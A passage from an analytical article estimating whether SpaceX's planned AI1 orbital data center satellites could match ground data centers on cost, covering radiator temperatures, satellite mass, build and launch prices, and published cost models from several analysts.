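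Both faces radiate. SpaceX says so in the video, and the temperatures confirm it. Spread over the two faces of a 110-square-metre panel, 150 kilowatts is 682 watts per square metre of face. Ignoring absorbed heat for the moment, and taking an emissivity of 0.9, the panel's temperature is

*T* = (682 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ ≈ 340 K, or 67 °C

If only one face radiated, the same calculation would give 131 °C, which is too hot for AI chips. The 110 square metres must also be the area of one face. If SpaceX had counted both faces, each square metre would have to emit twice as much heat, and the panel would again be at 131 °C.

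So the radiator is about the right size, but 67 °C is the best case. SpaceX plans to keep the panels edge-on to the Sun, which removes the largest source of unwanted heat, but the Earth and the rest of the satellite still warm them with infrared and reflected sunlight. Turyshev assumes that each face absorbs 150 watts per square metre, in which case the panel has to run at 84 °C. He also assumes that the solar wings and other parts block 15% of its view of space, which raises the temperature to 99 °C. These are averages for a large and complicated satellite, and AI1 may do better because the Sun is always off to one side in a dawn-dusk orbit, which is close to the most favourable geometry.

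The chips have to be hotter than the radiator, or heat wouldn't flow from one to the other. Turyshev counts temperature drops in the chip's packaging, the cold plate, the coolant loop and the panel itself. He uses 77 °C for the radiator, which he considers close to the limit of what high-performance processors can tolerate once those drops are added. On the ground, Nvidia designs its liquid-cooled racks for water that arrives at up to about 45 °C. At that temperature AI1's radiator would shed only 115 kilowatts, even if it absorbed no heat from its surroundings, and the chips alone draw more than that on average. SpaceX will need to run its coolant hotter than ground data centers do, or run the chips below their rated power when the radiator can't shed enough heat.

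Critics often point to the International Space Station's radiators. The station's main cooling system uses 325 square metres of radiator to reject about 70 kilowatts of heat, half of what one GB300 rack produces, according to *To Boldly Go*, a cost study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* gives the area as 422 square metres. AI1 is supposed to shed six to eight times as much heat per square metre as the station, depending on which area is used.

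That is less implausible than it sounds. The station's ammonia loops run only a few degrees above freezing because they cool a place where people live, and a panel at 67 °C radiates more than twice as much as one at 4 °C. The rest of the gap comes from different geometry and thirty-year-old technology. The comparison does show that nobody has much experience with radiators like AI1's. Musk, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says SpaceX knows how to reject heat because it flies more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. But each of those handles far less heat than an AI1 would.

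### Why Turyshev's satellite is so much heavier

For 120 kilowatts of computing, Turyshev's method requires 300 square metres of radiator, nearly three times the 110 that SpaceX plans. Turyshev counts radiating surface, and assigns five kilograms to each square metre of it. A panel that radiates from both faces has two square metres of surface for each square metre of panel, so 150 square metres of panel would be enough. The remaining difference of 40 square metres comes from his allowances for absorbed heat and blocked view. His radiator also runs at 77 °C, ten degrees hotter than AI1's best case, and a cooler one would need more area.

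AI1's 150 kilowatts of solar panels cover about 600 square metres, at 250 watts per square metre. Turyshev would give the same satellite panels that produce about 200 kilowatts when new, to make up for losses and ageing. The June design had no such allowance, unless SpaceX's 150 kilowatts is the output at the end of the satellite's life.

Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, reported in October that each satellite will have more than 250 kilowatts of panels and a wingspan of over 75 metres, up from 70 metres in June. If the computing power grew along with the panels, the mass per kilowatt may not have changed. If the computing power stayed at 120 kilowatts, the mass in the June specifications looks unachievable. Even at 165 watts per kilogram, the top of Turyshev's range, a 250-kilowatt array weighs 1.5 tons, or nearly 13 kilograms per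 kilowatt of computing.

The mass per kilowatt also depends on which equipment is counted. Turyshev's reference design has 20 computing satellites and four that relay their data, and the relays add five kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX can leave these out because Starlink already relays data. The phrase "vehicle efficiency" suggests that SpaceX's ton covers the whole satellite, including the chips, but the company doesn't break the figure down.

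The next table rebuilds the estimate in steps. The first column is Turyshev's base case, with the fixed mass of his reference cluster. The second keeps his weights but uses AI1's June dimensions and leaves out the relay satellites. The third also uses the lightest value in each of his ranges.

| Kilograms per kilowatt of average computing power | Turyshev's base case | AI1's size, Turyshev's weights | AI1's size, lightest weights |
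|---|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays | 16.9 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Batteries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 32 | 16 |

Giving the satellite AI1's dimensions and Starlink's help closes about half of the gap between the first and last columns. The rest depends on how light SpaceX can make each part. If every part's weight is at the low end of its range, AI1 would weigh about two tons. That fits SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton if the figure refers to peak power, but not if it refers to average power.

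The lightest radiators in that last column are probably too optimistic. At two kilograms per square metre, they would have to shed 680 watts of heat per kilogram at AI1's temperature. Forethought estimates 170 to 360 watts per kilogram for lightweight carbon-fibre radiators, compared with about 13 for the space station's, and notes that nobody has deployed such radiators at the necessary scale. Its estimate also assumes passive panels, whereas AI1's are filled with liquid and have spare pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding, which add weight. AI1 needs these precautions because the expected number of punctures grows in proportion to the radiator's area and its years in orbit. At Forethought's best figure, AI1's radiators would weigh about 420 kilograms, and the total would rise to 18 kilograms per kilowatt. Batteries big enough for the longest eclipse would raise it above 20.

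The SemiAnalysis study provides a rough check. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of launching a 30.5-kilowatt satellite at $1.6 million and Falcon 9's launch cost at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. If they used those rates for the satellite, it weighs roughly 900 to 1,100 kilograms, or 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt. That satellite uses today's technology and is much smaller than AI1, so the mass of its frame and flight electronics is spread over fewer kilowatts.

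SpaceX knows what its Starlink arrays weigh and outsiders don't, so it deserves some benefit of the doubt on the largest item. But reaching 14 kilograms per kilowatt requires every part to weigh no more than the lightest value Turyshev considers realistic. For the first satellites, 20 to 35 kilograms per kilowatt seems a safer assumption. Spacecraft also tend to gain weight between early design and launch, so engineers allow a margin for it.

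The disagreement over satellite mass matters less if Starship gets cheap. At $200 per kilogram, launching 30 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 14 adds $3,200 per kilowatt, about an eighth of what the chips cost. At Falcon 9's $1,500 per kilogram, it adds $24,000, almost as much as the chips.

### What the satellite costs to build

Building a satellite, like launching it, costs more as its mass rises. Turyshev's break-even condition requires the sum of the building and launch costs per kilogram to be low. He leaves the building cost for each company to fill in.

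Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer who has compared the costs of orbital and ground data centers, estimates that a Starlink V2 satellite costs about $22 per watt. At that price, one AI1 would cost $2.6 million without its chips, and the satellites for one gigawatt would cost $22 billion before launch. If Starship lowers the price of launch to $200 per kilogram, launching the 14 kilograms needed for each kilowatt would cost $2,800. The satellite itself would cost $22,000 per kilowatt, nearly eight times as much.

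Nishball and colleagues arrive at more than twice McCalip's figure. They estimate that a 30.5-kilowatt satellite in 2026 would cost $3.1 million, excluding the computers. Subtracting $1.6 million for launch leaves $1.5 million, or $49 per watt. They consider a handful of satellites this small well below an economic scale, so this figure is closer to the price of a prototype than to SpaceX's cost in factory production. They also say that radiators, solar arrays and launch must get considerably cheaper before orbital computing makes sense.

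Forethought is far more optimistic. In its middle scenario, a gigawatt in orbit costs $35 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. The remaining $9.4 billion must cover the solar panels, the radiators, the rest of the satellites, launch at $100 per kilogram, and extra hardware to make up for failed chips.

| Estimate | What it covers | Dollars per watt | One AI1 at 120 kW |
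|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues | Small satellite with 2026 technology, without chips or launch | 49 | $5.9 million |
| McCalip | Starlink V2, without launch | 22 | $2.6 million |
| Forethought's middle scenario | Everything except computing hardware, including launch | 9.4 | $1.1 million |

If McCalip is right about the cost of a satellite, Forethought's middle scenario is too low by at least $12.6 billion per gigawatt. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's report questioned its budget of $4 billion per gigawatt for satellite hardware other than the panels and radiators. The commenter thought this had to cover a lot of propulsion, guidance, laser links, batteries, assembly and testing across thousands of spacecraft, and found little in the report about how much more complex a satellite is than a modular building. The objection seems fair, because the budget comes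 to $480,000 for each AI1, and assembly and testing alone could use up a good part of that unless the production line is very efficient.

Forethought's estimate implies that radiators would have to cost about a thousand times less per square metre than the space station's. It expects all the cooling hardware to make up 2% to 5% of the total cost, which in the middle scenario is $0.7 billion to $1.8 billion per gigawatt. For AI1's 110 square metres, this works out to between about $800 and $1,900 per square metre. SemiAnalysis estimates that the space station's system cost $340 million to $500 million, or more than $1 million per square metre. That price is a bad guide to the cost of a mass-produced AI1, because NASA was buying one system for a crewed station, and Nishball and colleagues themselves call it bloated. But a thousandfold reduction is a lot to assume without evidence, and nobody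 has yet mass-produced a liquid radiator for orbit, so its cost is unknown.

### What mass production might achieve

SpaceX argues that AI1 will be cheap because it is simpler than a Starlink satellite. In the June video, Musk said a Starlink carries very large phased-array antennas, dish antennas and many laser links. AI1 needs solar cells, a radiator and a few laser links. SpaceX says it developed much of AI1's technology, including the solar arrays, for Starlink V3, and Musk claims the design requires no new inventions.

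This argument is sound but incomplete. A Starlink satellite uses most of its power for radio equipment, and the $22 per watt includes the cost of that equipment. If antennas and their electronics were half the cost, leaving them out would reduce the figure to $11. But AI1 also needs parts that a Starlink lacks or has only in a much smaller form, including pumped radiators, their shielding and a power system for a rack's worth of chips.

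The solar cells are probably the most promising part. At 250 watts per square metre, AI1's arrays would convert about 18% of the sunlight that reaches them. That suggests silicon cells, which factories on the ground already make very cheaply, rather than the multi-layer cells on many other spacecraft, which reach about 30% but cost far more. Forethought adds that panels in space need no weatherproofing, heavy mounts or grid inverters. With silicon, SpaceX would be accepting a larger and heavier array in exchange for a cheaper one, a trade that improves as launch gets cheaper.

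SpaceX intends to make both the solar panels and the satellites at its Gigasat Factory in Bastrop. TechSpot reports that the plant will cover 11 million square feet, about a square kilometre. In June the solar factory was under construction, work on the satellite building was due to start soon, and Musk expected "some reasonable volume" from the whole site by the end of 2027. SpaceX has published a target for the cost of launch, but its Starmind page gives none for the cost per satellite or per watt, even though the satellites make up the larger share of the total cost.

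Starlink's history supports part of the case. SpaceX has built more than 10,000 satellites, in an industry that used to build communications satellites a few at a time for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. No other company has shown it can do this. But the Starlink V2 is already built by the thousand, so the $22 per watt includes the savings from mass production, and SpaceX can't count them again.

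Building more satellites could also lower the cost per watt. Suppose it falls by 20% each time the total number of satellites doubles, the same rate that Google found for SpaceX's launch prices. Starting from $22 per watt at 10,000 satellites, SpaceX would reach $11 after about 86,000 satellites. It would not reach $5.50 until about 740,000, when most of the planned constellation was already in orbit.

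The curve would predict lower costs if it followed the area of solar panel produced instead of the number of satellites. AI1's radiators are about the size of a Starlink V3's solar arrays, according to the video, so each AI1 would carry more than five times the panel area of a V3. Experience would then build up several times as fast per satellite, at least for the panels. A simpler design could also make costs drop suddenly at the start, as new rockets did for launch prices. Overall, $10 to $15 per watt looks achievable for satellites built in the tens of thousands. Getting below $5 per watt would mean building each spacecraft, including its radiators, thrusters and lasers, for less than $600,000.

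## What does the same computing cost on the ground?

Satellites can pay for themselves only if they cost less than the buildings, power equipment and electricity they replace. In *The finances of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that a typical US data center with one gigawatt of computing power and Nvidia's GB200 servers costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

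To combine building costs with running costs, Epoch turns each purchase into a yearly charge. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor,

CRF = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

where *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts and *r* is the yearly cost of the money tied up in it. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year. For these figures to fit together, servers and networking must account for roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion, and the building with its cooling and power equipment for $14 billion.

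| One gigawatt of computing power | Up front | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion | $29 billion |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and the rest | – | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | $42.5 billion |

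Epoch prices electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted towards the states with the most data center projects. It assumes that the servers draw 71% of their rated power on average and that cooling and other equipment add 14%, which brings consumption to about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year. Staff cost little. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* allows $100 million to $200 million a year for labour, or at most $1 billion over five years.

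### Why published totals differ

Andrew McCalip's model put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity on the ground at $15.9 billion over five years as of July 2026, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips, which would cost more than that on their own.

Epoch measures cost per gigawatt of power that reaches the computers, while the investment firm Bernstein measures it per gigawatt that the whole site draws and assumes that the racks get 78% of that power. In June, Bernstein estimated that a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks would cost $47.3 billion per gigawatt, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The racks made up $32.3 billion of that, and the land, building and electrical and cooling equipment about $15 billion. The total is about $60 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches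 the racks. Mujtaba (2026), in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, credits the $47 billion figure to Foxconn, but it is probably the same estimate as Bernstein's.

Most of the gap between Bernstein's $60 billion and Epoch's $38 billion comes from the price of the racks, which changes quickly. Bernstein's earlier total, based on GB200 racks, was $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). In October 2026, Bernstein cut its estimate for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it revised its assumptions about memory prices and storage. Its new total ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt depending on the chips, with Vera Rubin the most expensive, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

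The cost of everything except the racks is much steadier. Bernstein estimated it at about $15 billion per gigawatt in both 2025 and June 2026, or $19 billion per gigawatt of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which uses estimates for individual sites, gives $14 billion, on top of $30 billion for computing hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates $4.5 million for each installed Nvidia rack, including about $3 million for the rack itself. At 120 kilowatts a rack, the remaining $1.5 million comes to $12.5 billion per gigawatt. That estimate assumes the operator buys power rather than building a power plant.

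*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is an outlier, putting electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction at $26 billion to $40 billion and computing hardware at only $12 billion to $20 billion. Epoch's split is safer to use. The study cites Epoch as a source for its cost table, but Epoch's own model gives hardware a far larger share, and the items in the table add up to more than the stated total. If the study's figures were right, orbit could save two or three times as much as the other estimates suggest.

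The last big difference is how many years each analyst spreads the costs over. Epoch's $8.5 billion a year would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Bernstein spread its whole $47.3 billion, including buildings, over six years, which gives $7.9 billion a year without interest.

### Forethought's three ground cases

Forethought assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt in every case, on the ground and in orbit, which avoids the argument over chip prices. It counts that full amount in each five-year cycle but spreads other ground construction costs over 20 years, so each cycle includes a quarter of them.

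| Forethought's case | Five-year total | Total without computing hardware | Same, for 120 kW (one AI1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion | $1.4 million |
| Fully off-grid, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion | $2.0 million |
| On-site solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $1.3 million |

The two off-grid cases differ in cost mainly because of batteries. Forethought estimates that supplying one kilowatt around the clock from sunlight alone takes 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of storage, enough for more than three days. That system costs $20,307, including $14,000 for batteries. With a gas turbine for bad weather, 12 hours of storage is enough and the system costs $5,590. The turbine accounts for $562 of that, and its fuel bill is small because it runs only 10% of the time.

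With their cost spread over five years, these systems would supply power at 46 and 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over 20 years, the figures would be about 12 and 3 cents, ignoring interest and replacement batteries. The 20-year rule therefore makes power on the ground look cheap. It is reasonable for the panels, which last that long, but less so for the batteries.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, get much higher costs for solar power with batteries. They simulated the hourly load of an AI training site across the continental US, assuming a 7% discount rate, panels that last 25 years and one battery replacement. Sites that distribute the power as direct current, which panels produce and chips use, save an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with sites that convert it to alternating current. This implies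 average costs of about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour with direct current and 50 cents with alternating current.

At 41 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt data center running continuously would cost $18 billion over five years. That is more than Forethought budgets for everything except computing hardware in its fully off-grid case. The 41-cent average includes cloudy regions, so it overstates what a developer who can choose a sunny site would pay. Still, Forethought's $42.5 billion is probably too low for a site powered entirely by sunlight and batteries. Newkirk and colleagues find that such sites are rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone, and that their advantage is faster construction.

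### Electricity's share of the total

A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $526 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years, which is 7% of Forethought's total for a grid-connected data center. The table shows the same calculation at higher electricity prices, with the other $35 billion in costs held fixed.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Over five years | Share of five-year total |
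|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | $0.53 billion | $2.6 billion | 7% |
| 8.34 cents | $0.73 billion | $3.7 billion | 9% |
| 10 cents | $0.88 billion | $4.4 billion | 11% |
| 15 cents | $1.31 billion | $6.6 billion | 16% |
| 20 cents | $1.75 billion | $8.8 billion | 20% |

Other estimates give similar shares. In Epoch's model, electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that an Nvidia rack uses $105,000 of electricity a year, which is about 10% of what it costs to install and run the rack for five years. Bernstein used 15 cents, which it considers a high price, and still concluded that capital spending, not electricity, is the main burden on an AI data center.

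Google's researchers give a wider range for the price of power at US data centers, from $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year, according to TechTarget. That equals 6.5 to 34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the top of that range, electricity would cost $15 billion per gigawatt over five years, a large expense even beside the more than $25 billion for the computers. At ordinary grid prices, free sunlight would save only $3 billion or $4 billion over the same period.

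### The most that orbit can save

SpaceX has to buy or make the chips whether they run in orbit or on the ground. It could leave out some of the rack's hardware in orbit, but this would take little off the rack's price because the heavy parts are mostly cheap. In Bernstein's June breakdown of a $9.1 million Vera Rubin rack, cooling and power supplies came to only about $310,000. Processors, memory, storage and networking made up nearly all the rest.

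Orbit can therefore save only the rest of the costs Forethought counts, which are 32% of the total for a grid-connected data center, 30% for solar with gas backup, and 40% for the fully off-grid site. Even if SpaceX got its satellites and launches for free, it could not cut the cost of computing by more than those shares.

More expensive chips reduce the maximum percentage that orbit could save. A Vera Rubin rack costs about $34,000 per kilowatt, based on Bernstein's October price and the 220-kilowatt rating Bernstein gave in June. That is a third more than Forethought assumes. With the other costs unchanged, the maximum saving compared with the grid-connected case would fall from 32% to 26%, although the saving in dollars would stay the same.

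Interest also affects the size of the saving. In Epoch's model, everything except servers and networking costs $13.5 billion over five years. If Epoch ignored interest and spread the cost of the building over 20 years, as Forethought does, the figure would be about $8 billion. Including interest is more realistic, but a fair comparison then has to include it for the satellites too.

Given these estimates, $11 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt ($11,000 to $14,000 per kilowatt) over five years seems a fair range for what orbit could save compared with a well-chosen site on the ground. This is the saving *G* in the break-even formula. Satellites built for $10 to $15 per watt would use up most or all of this saving before launch, and at McCalip's $22 per watt they would cost more than orbit could save in any of Forethought's three cases.

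### Ground costs are moving too

Newer chips do far more work with the same power. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that early Vera Rubin racks running DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 racks and five times the performance per dollar. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia's own figure is about ten times as many tokens per megawatt.

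This helps data centers in orbit and on the ground equally per kilowatt, because satellites can carry the new chips too. But a job that needs less than a fifth as much power also needs less than a fifth as much electricity, cooling and building on the ground, so moving it to orbit saves correspondingly less.

Cheaper solar cells would also lower costs both in orbit and on the ground, while cheaper batteries would mainly lower them on the ground. If storage fell from $175 to $50 per kilowatt-hour, Forethought's fully off-grid power system would cost about half as much. Distributing the power as direct current would reduce the cost further. Gas turbines could get more expensive, since buyers now wait years for them, but tripling their price would add only $1.1 billion to the cost of building a gigawatt with Forethought's hybrid design, or less than $300 million to each five-year cycle.

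SpaceX also plans to use the Starmind design on the ground. On 4 August 2026 Musk posted that a version without the solar panels and radiators would go into the company's data centers and bring a "major improvement in data center efficiency", according to BASENOR's *Starmind V1 in Data Centers* (2026). Accounts of SpaceX's earnings call that day confirm the plan. Longport's *SpaceX (Trans): AI turns profitable for the first time* describes the satellites as essentially optimised Vera Rubin computers, and reports that SpaceX will use the same design on the ground because it beats standard racks on cost and performance. *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) also mentions a simplified ground version. SpaceX has not published figures for the improvement.

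If the design does make computing cheaper, it would help SpaceX but do little to strengthen the case for orbit. A cheaper, more compact computer would lower costs both on the ground and in orbit, and if it also needed less building and cooling, moving to orbit could save less. SpaceX's own chips would not favour orbit either, since the company could also install them in Memphis.

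## At what launch cost would orbit match the ground?

Turyshev splits the satellite's side of the break-even condition into its parts. Launch and construction, plus links and operations, must cost no more per kilowatt than the ground infrastructure they replace:

(*L* + *B*) × *m* + *C*(link) + *C*(ops) ≤ *C*(ground)

*L* is still the launch cost per kilogram and *m* is still the mass per kilowatt, but *B* is now the cost of building a kilogram of satellite. *C*(link) is the cost of moving data between the satellite and the ground, and *C*(ops) covers insurance, disposal and other costs that don't grow with mass.

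Turyshev puts ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region, the amount of backup equipment and how much of the grid connection the developer pays for. Dividing that figure by the orbital system's mass per kilowatt gives the most that launch and construction together can cost per kilogram if orbit is to match the ground, assuming links and operations cost nothing.

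| Ground infrastructure per kilowatt | Allowance at 40 kg per kilowatt | Allowance at SpaceX's 14 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $250 | $700 |
| $20,000 | $500 | $1,400 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | $2,800 |

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, Falcon 9's public price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance for building and launching a satellite. SpaceX's rated mass of 14 kilograms per kilowatt allows much more spending per kilogram, but a satellite that costs $10 to $15 per watt would then cost $700 to $1,050 per kilogram to build. That uses up the whole allowance if ground infrastructure costs $10,000 per kilowatt, and leaves $350 to $700 per kilogram for launch if it costs $20,000.

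Few sites on the ground cost close to $40,000 per kilowatt. Epoch and Bernstein put the cost of everything except the computers at about $14,000 and $19,000 per kilowatt, respectively. Turyshev also compares only purchase prices, which favors orbit because a building lasts three or four times as long as a satellite, but favors the ground because it leaves out the electricity bill. The five-year saving of $11,000 to $14,000 per kilowatt estimated above accounts for both lifespan and electricity. For orbit to match the ground, launch and construction together could therefore cost at most $275 to $350 per kilogram if the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or $770 to $980 if it weighs 14.

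Cutting mass probably helps less than the formula predicts. The formula keeps *B* fixed as *m* falls, but thin radiators and high-output solar arrays tend to cost more per kilogram than heavier ones, so a satellite half the weight is unlikely to cost half as much to build.

Communications are a minor expense for a chatbot, but they could decide whether orbit matches the ground for work on large video files. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kilogram at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or by $70 at 14. In one of Turyshev's examples, a job moves 15 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour of computing, at just under one cent per gigabyte. Its data bill is equivalent to about $10,000 per kilowatt of capital cost, nearly all of what orbit saves. A 120-kilowatt rack producing a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, would send down only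 about 0.1 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, its link would cost less than $100 per kilowatt.

### Thresholds for power alone

Two of the best-known comparisons concern the cost of power and leave out most of the satellite. One comes from Google's study for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for AI satellites. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's researchers calculate a "launched power price", which is the cost of launching a satellite divided by the power of its solar panels and by its years in service:

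launched power price = (mass × launch price) / (power × lifetime)

Their main example is the Starlink V2 Mini. It weighs 575 kilograms, and they estimate from the area of its panels that it generates about 28 kilowatts. Spread over a five-year life, the cost of launching it is $14,700 per kilowatt a year at $3,600 per kilogram, and about $810 at $200 per kilogram. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year for power, so the second figure is within their range.

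By this measure, launch costs the same as the cheapest ground power at about $140 per kilogram and the most expensive at about $740. The type of satellite matters as much as the rocket. At $200 per kilogram, Google calculates $7,500 per kilowatt a year for a OneWeb internet satellite and $6,900 for an Iridium phone satellite, because both carry far more mass per kilowatt. AI1's rated mass would give about $570 per kilowatt of computing power, at the bottom of Google's range for the ground.

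Google's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the data center, and Google says it is not a full economic analysis. Including both costs makes orbit look worse. Epoch's model puts the building, cooling and power equipment on the ground at about $1,800 per kilowatt a year, which raises the ground total to $2,400 to $4,800. At McCalip's $22 per watt, a satellite costs $4,400 per kilowatt a year over five years, even without interest. Launch at $200 per kilogram brings the orbital total to about $5,200, more than the most expensive ground site. If the satellite cost $10 per watt, the total would be $2,800, which is competitive with many places on Earth. Google's result shows that launch could stop being the obstacle, but it is little evidence that satellites would be cheaper than data centers on the ground.

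*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* has the same gap. It correctly calls a launch cost of $2 billion per gigawatt modest beside the capital cost of a ground data center, but launch is only part of the cost of replacing the building.

In the other power comparison, Forethought estimates that supplying one kilowatt around the clock would cost the same in orbit as on the ground if launch cost about $250 per kilogram. The orbital estimate assumes solar arrays like Starlink's, and the ground estimate assumes off-grid solar power, including the storage and backup needed for nights and bad weather. At $50 per kilogram, Forethought expects solar power in orbit to cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than any source on the ground today.

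The $250 figure compares only the cost of the power supply with that of an expensive kind of ground power. It leaves out the radiators, the rest of the satellite and the chips that fail in orbit. Grid power at 6 to 8 cents is much harder to beat. For a whole data center, Forethought's own estimate of the break-even launch cost is closer to $100.

### Whole data centers

McCalip, head of research and development at Varda Space Industries, publishes his comparison as an open calculator and updates the inputs as evidence comes in. On 20 July 2026 it gave a five-year cost for a gigawatt of $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, TechTarget reported. Launch and hardware accounted for most of the gap.

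If the orbital total uses his $22 per watt for satellites, they cost $22 billion, leaving about $29 billion for launch and everything else. If all of that went to launch at $1,500 per kilogram, the satellites would weigh about 19 kilograms per kilowatt, close to the 20 in Google's Starlink example. On those inputs, orbit could not match the ground even if launch were free, because SpaceX would first have to build satellites for less than $15.90 per watt.

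Forethought is more hopeful. It estimates the cost of a gigawatt over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware, in three orbital cases:

| Forethought's orbital case | Launch cost per kilogram | Server mass compared with the ground | Five-year total | Total without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $250 | No reduction given | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
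| Middle | $100 | 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Optimistic | $50 | 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

On a straight line between the conservative and middle cases, orbit breaks even with Forethought's ground totals at launch costs of about $130 per kilogram for grid power ($37.6 billion), $120 for solar with gas ($36.8 billion) and $185 for solar with batteries ($42.5 billion).

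But other things change along that line besides launch cost. The total falls by $13.2 billion between the conservative and middle cases. If the satellites weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt in both, cheaper launch would save $6 billion of that. The rest would have to come from lighter and cheaper hardware, so the middle case assumes a much better satellite as well as $100 launches.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that a small system with 16 Nvidia B300 chips and 30.5 kilowatts of power, using 2026 technology, would cost $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground, including the computers. They convert these figures to monthly costs, using a separate cost of capital for each location, and add running costs. They get $8.64 per chip per hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, a ratio of 3.6.

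Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the orbital price. Without launch, the system would still cost $2.5 million, almost 80% more than on the ground. Its satellite would also last five years, compared with fifteen for a ground facility. Because of that difference in lifetime, the monthly capital cost of everything except the computers is 18 times as high in orbit.

Nishball and colleagues expect orbital data centers to cost about 30% more than those on the ground in the early 2030s, and about the same around 2040. They assume that launch eventually costs about $250 per kilogram and that radiators and solar arrays also get much cheaper. Forethought's conservative case uses the same launch cost, and its orbital data center costs 28% more than the grid-connected one, so the two estimates roughly agree when their assumptions are similar.

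They also model an "Elon Musk" case in which new capacity on the ground becomes scarce and expensive after 2028, and orbit reaches near-parity by the early 2030s. This case assumes no extra drop in launch costs, so the earlier date is mainly a forecast about power and permits on Earth.

### Turyshev's later estimates

Turyshev's latest analysis, from the autumn, estimates that even with launch at $100 per kilogram, orbital data centers would cost 19% to 29% more than ground ones at current electricity prices (Tomaswick 2026, *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*). Electricity on the ground would have to cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for the two to match. Industrial data centers in Texas pay less than a third of that, and industrial users in California pay around 21 cents.

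These percentages are almost certainly shares of a total cost that includes the chips. Raising the price of electricity from 8 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $7,400 per kilowatt over five years, which falls within the $7,100 to $10,900 that equals 19% to 29% of Forethought's grid-connected total. Compared with the cost of a ground facility without its chips, the same gap would be 60% to 90%.

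The result may not apply to a satellite like AI1, because Turyshev's systems are heavier and need regular deliveries. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes a cluster that robots can repair, which weighs 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt and needs about 6.6 kilograms per kilowatt of parts and supplies each year. If the latest analysis uses similar figures, SpaceX would have to launch 83 to 108 kilograms per kilowatt over five years. At $100 per kilogram, that would cost $8,300 to $10,800 per kilowatt, about as much as the whole gap, so a lower launch price would narrow the gap considerably. Launching AI1 at its rated mass would cost $1,400 per kilowatt at the same price. If a satellite that light were still $7,000 per kilowatt more expensive than the ground, even free launch would close only a fifth of the gap.

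### Banks and consultancies

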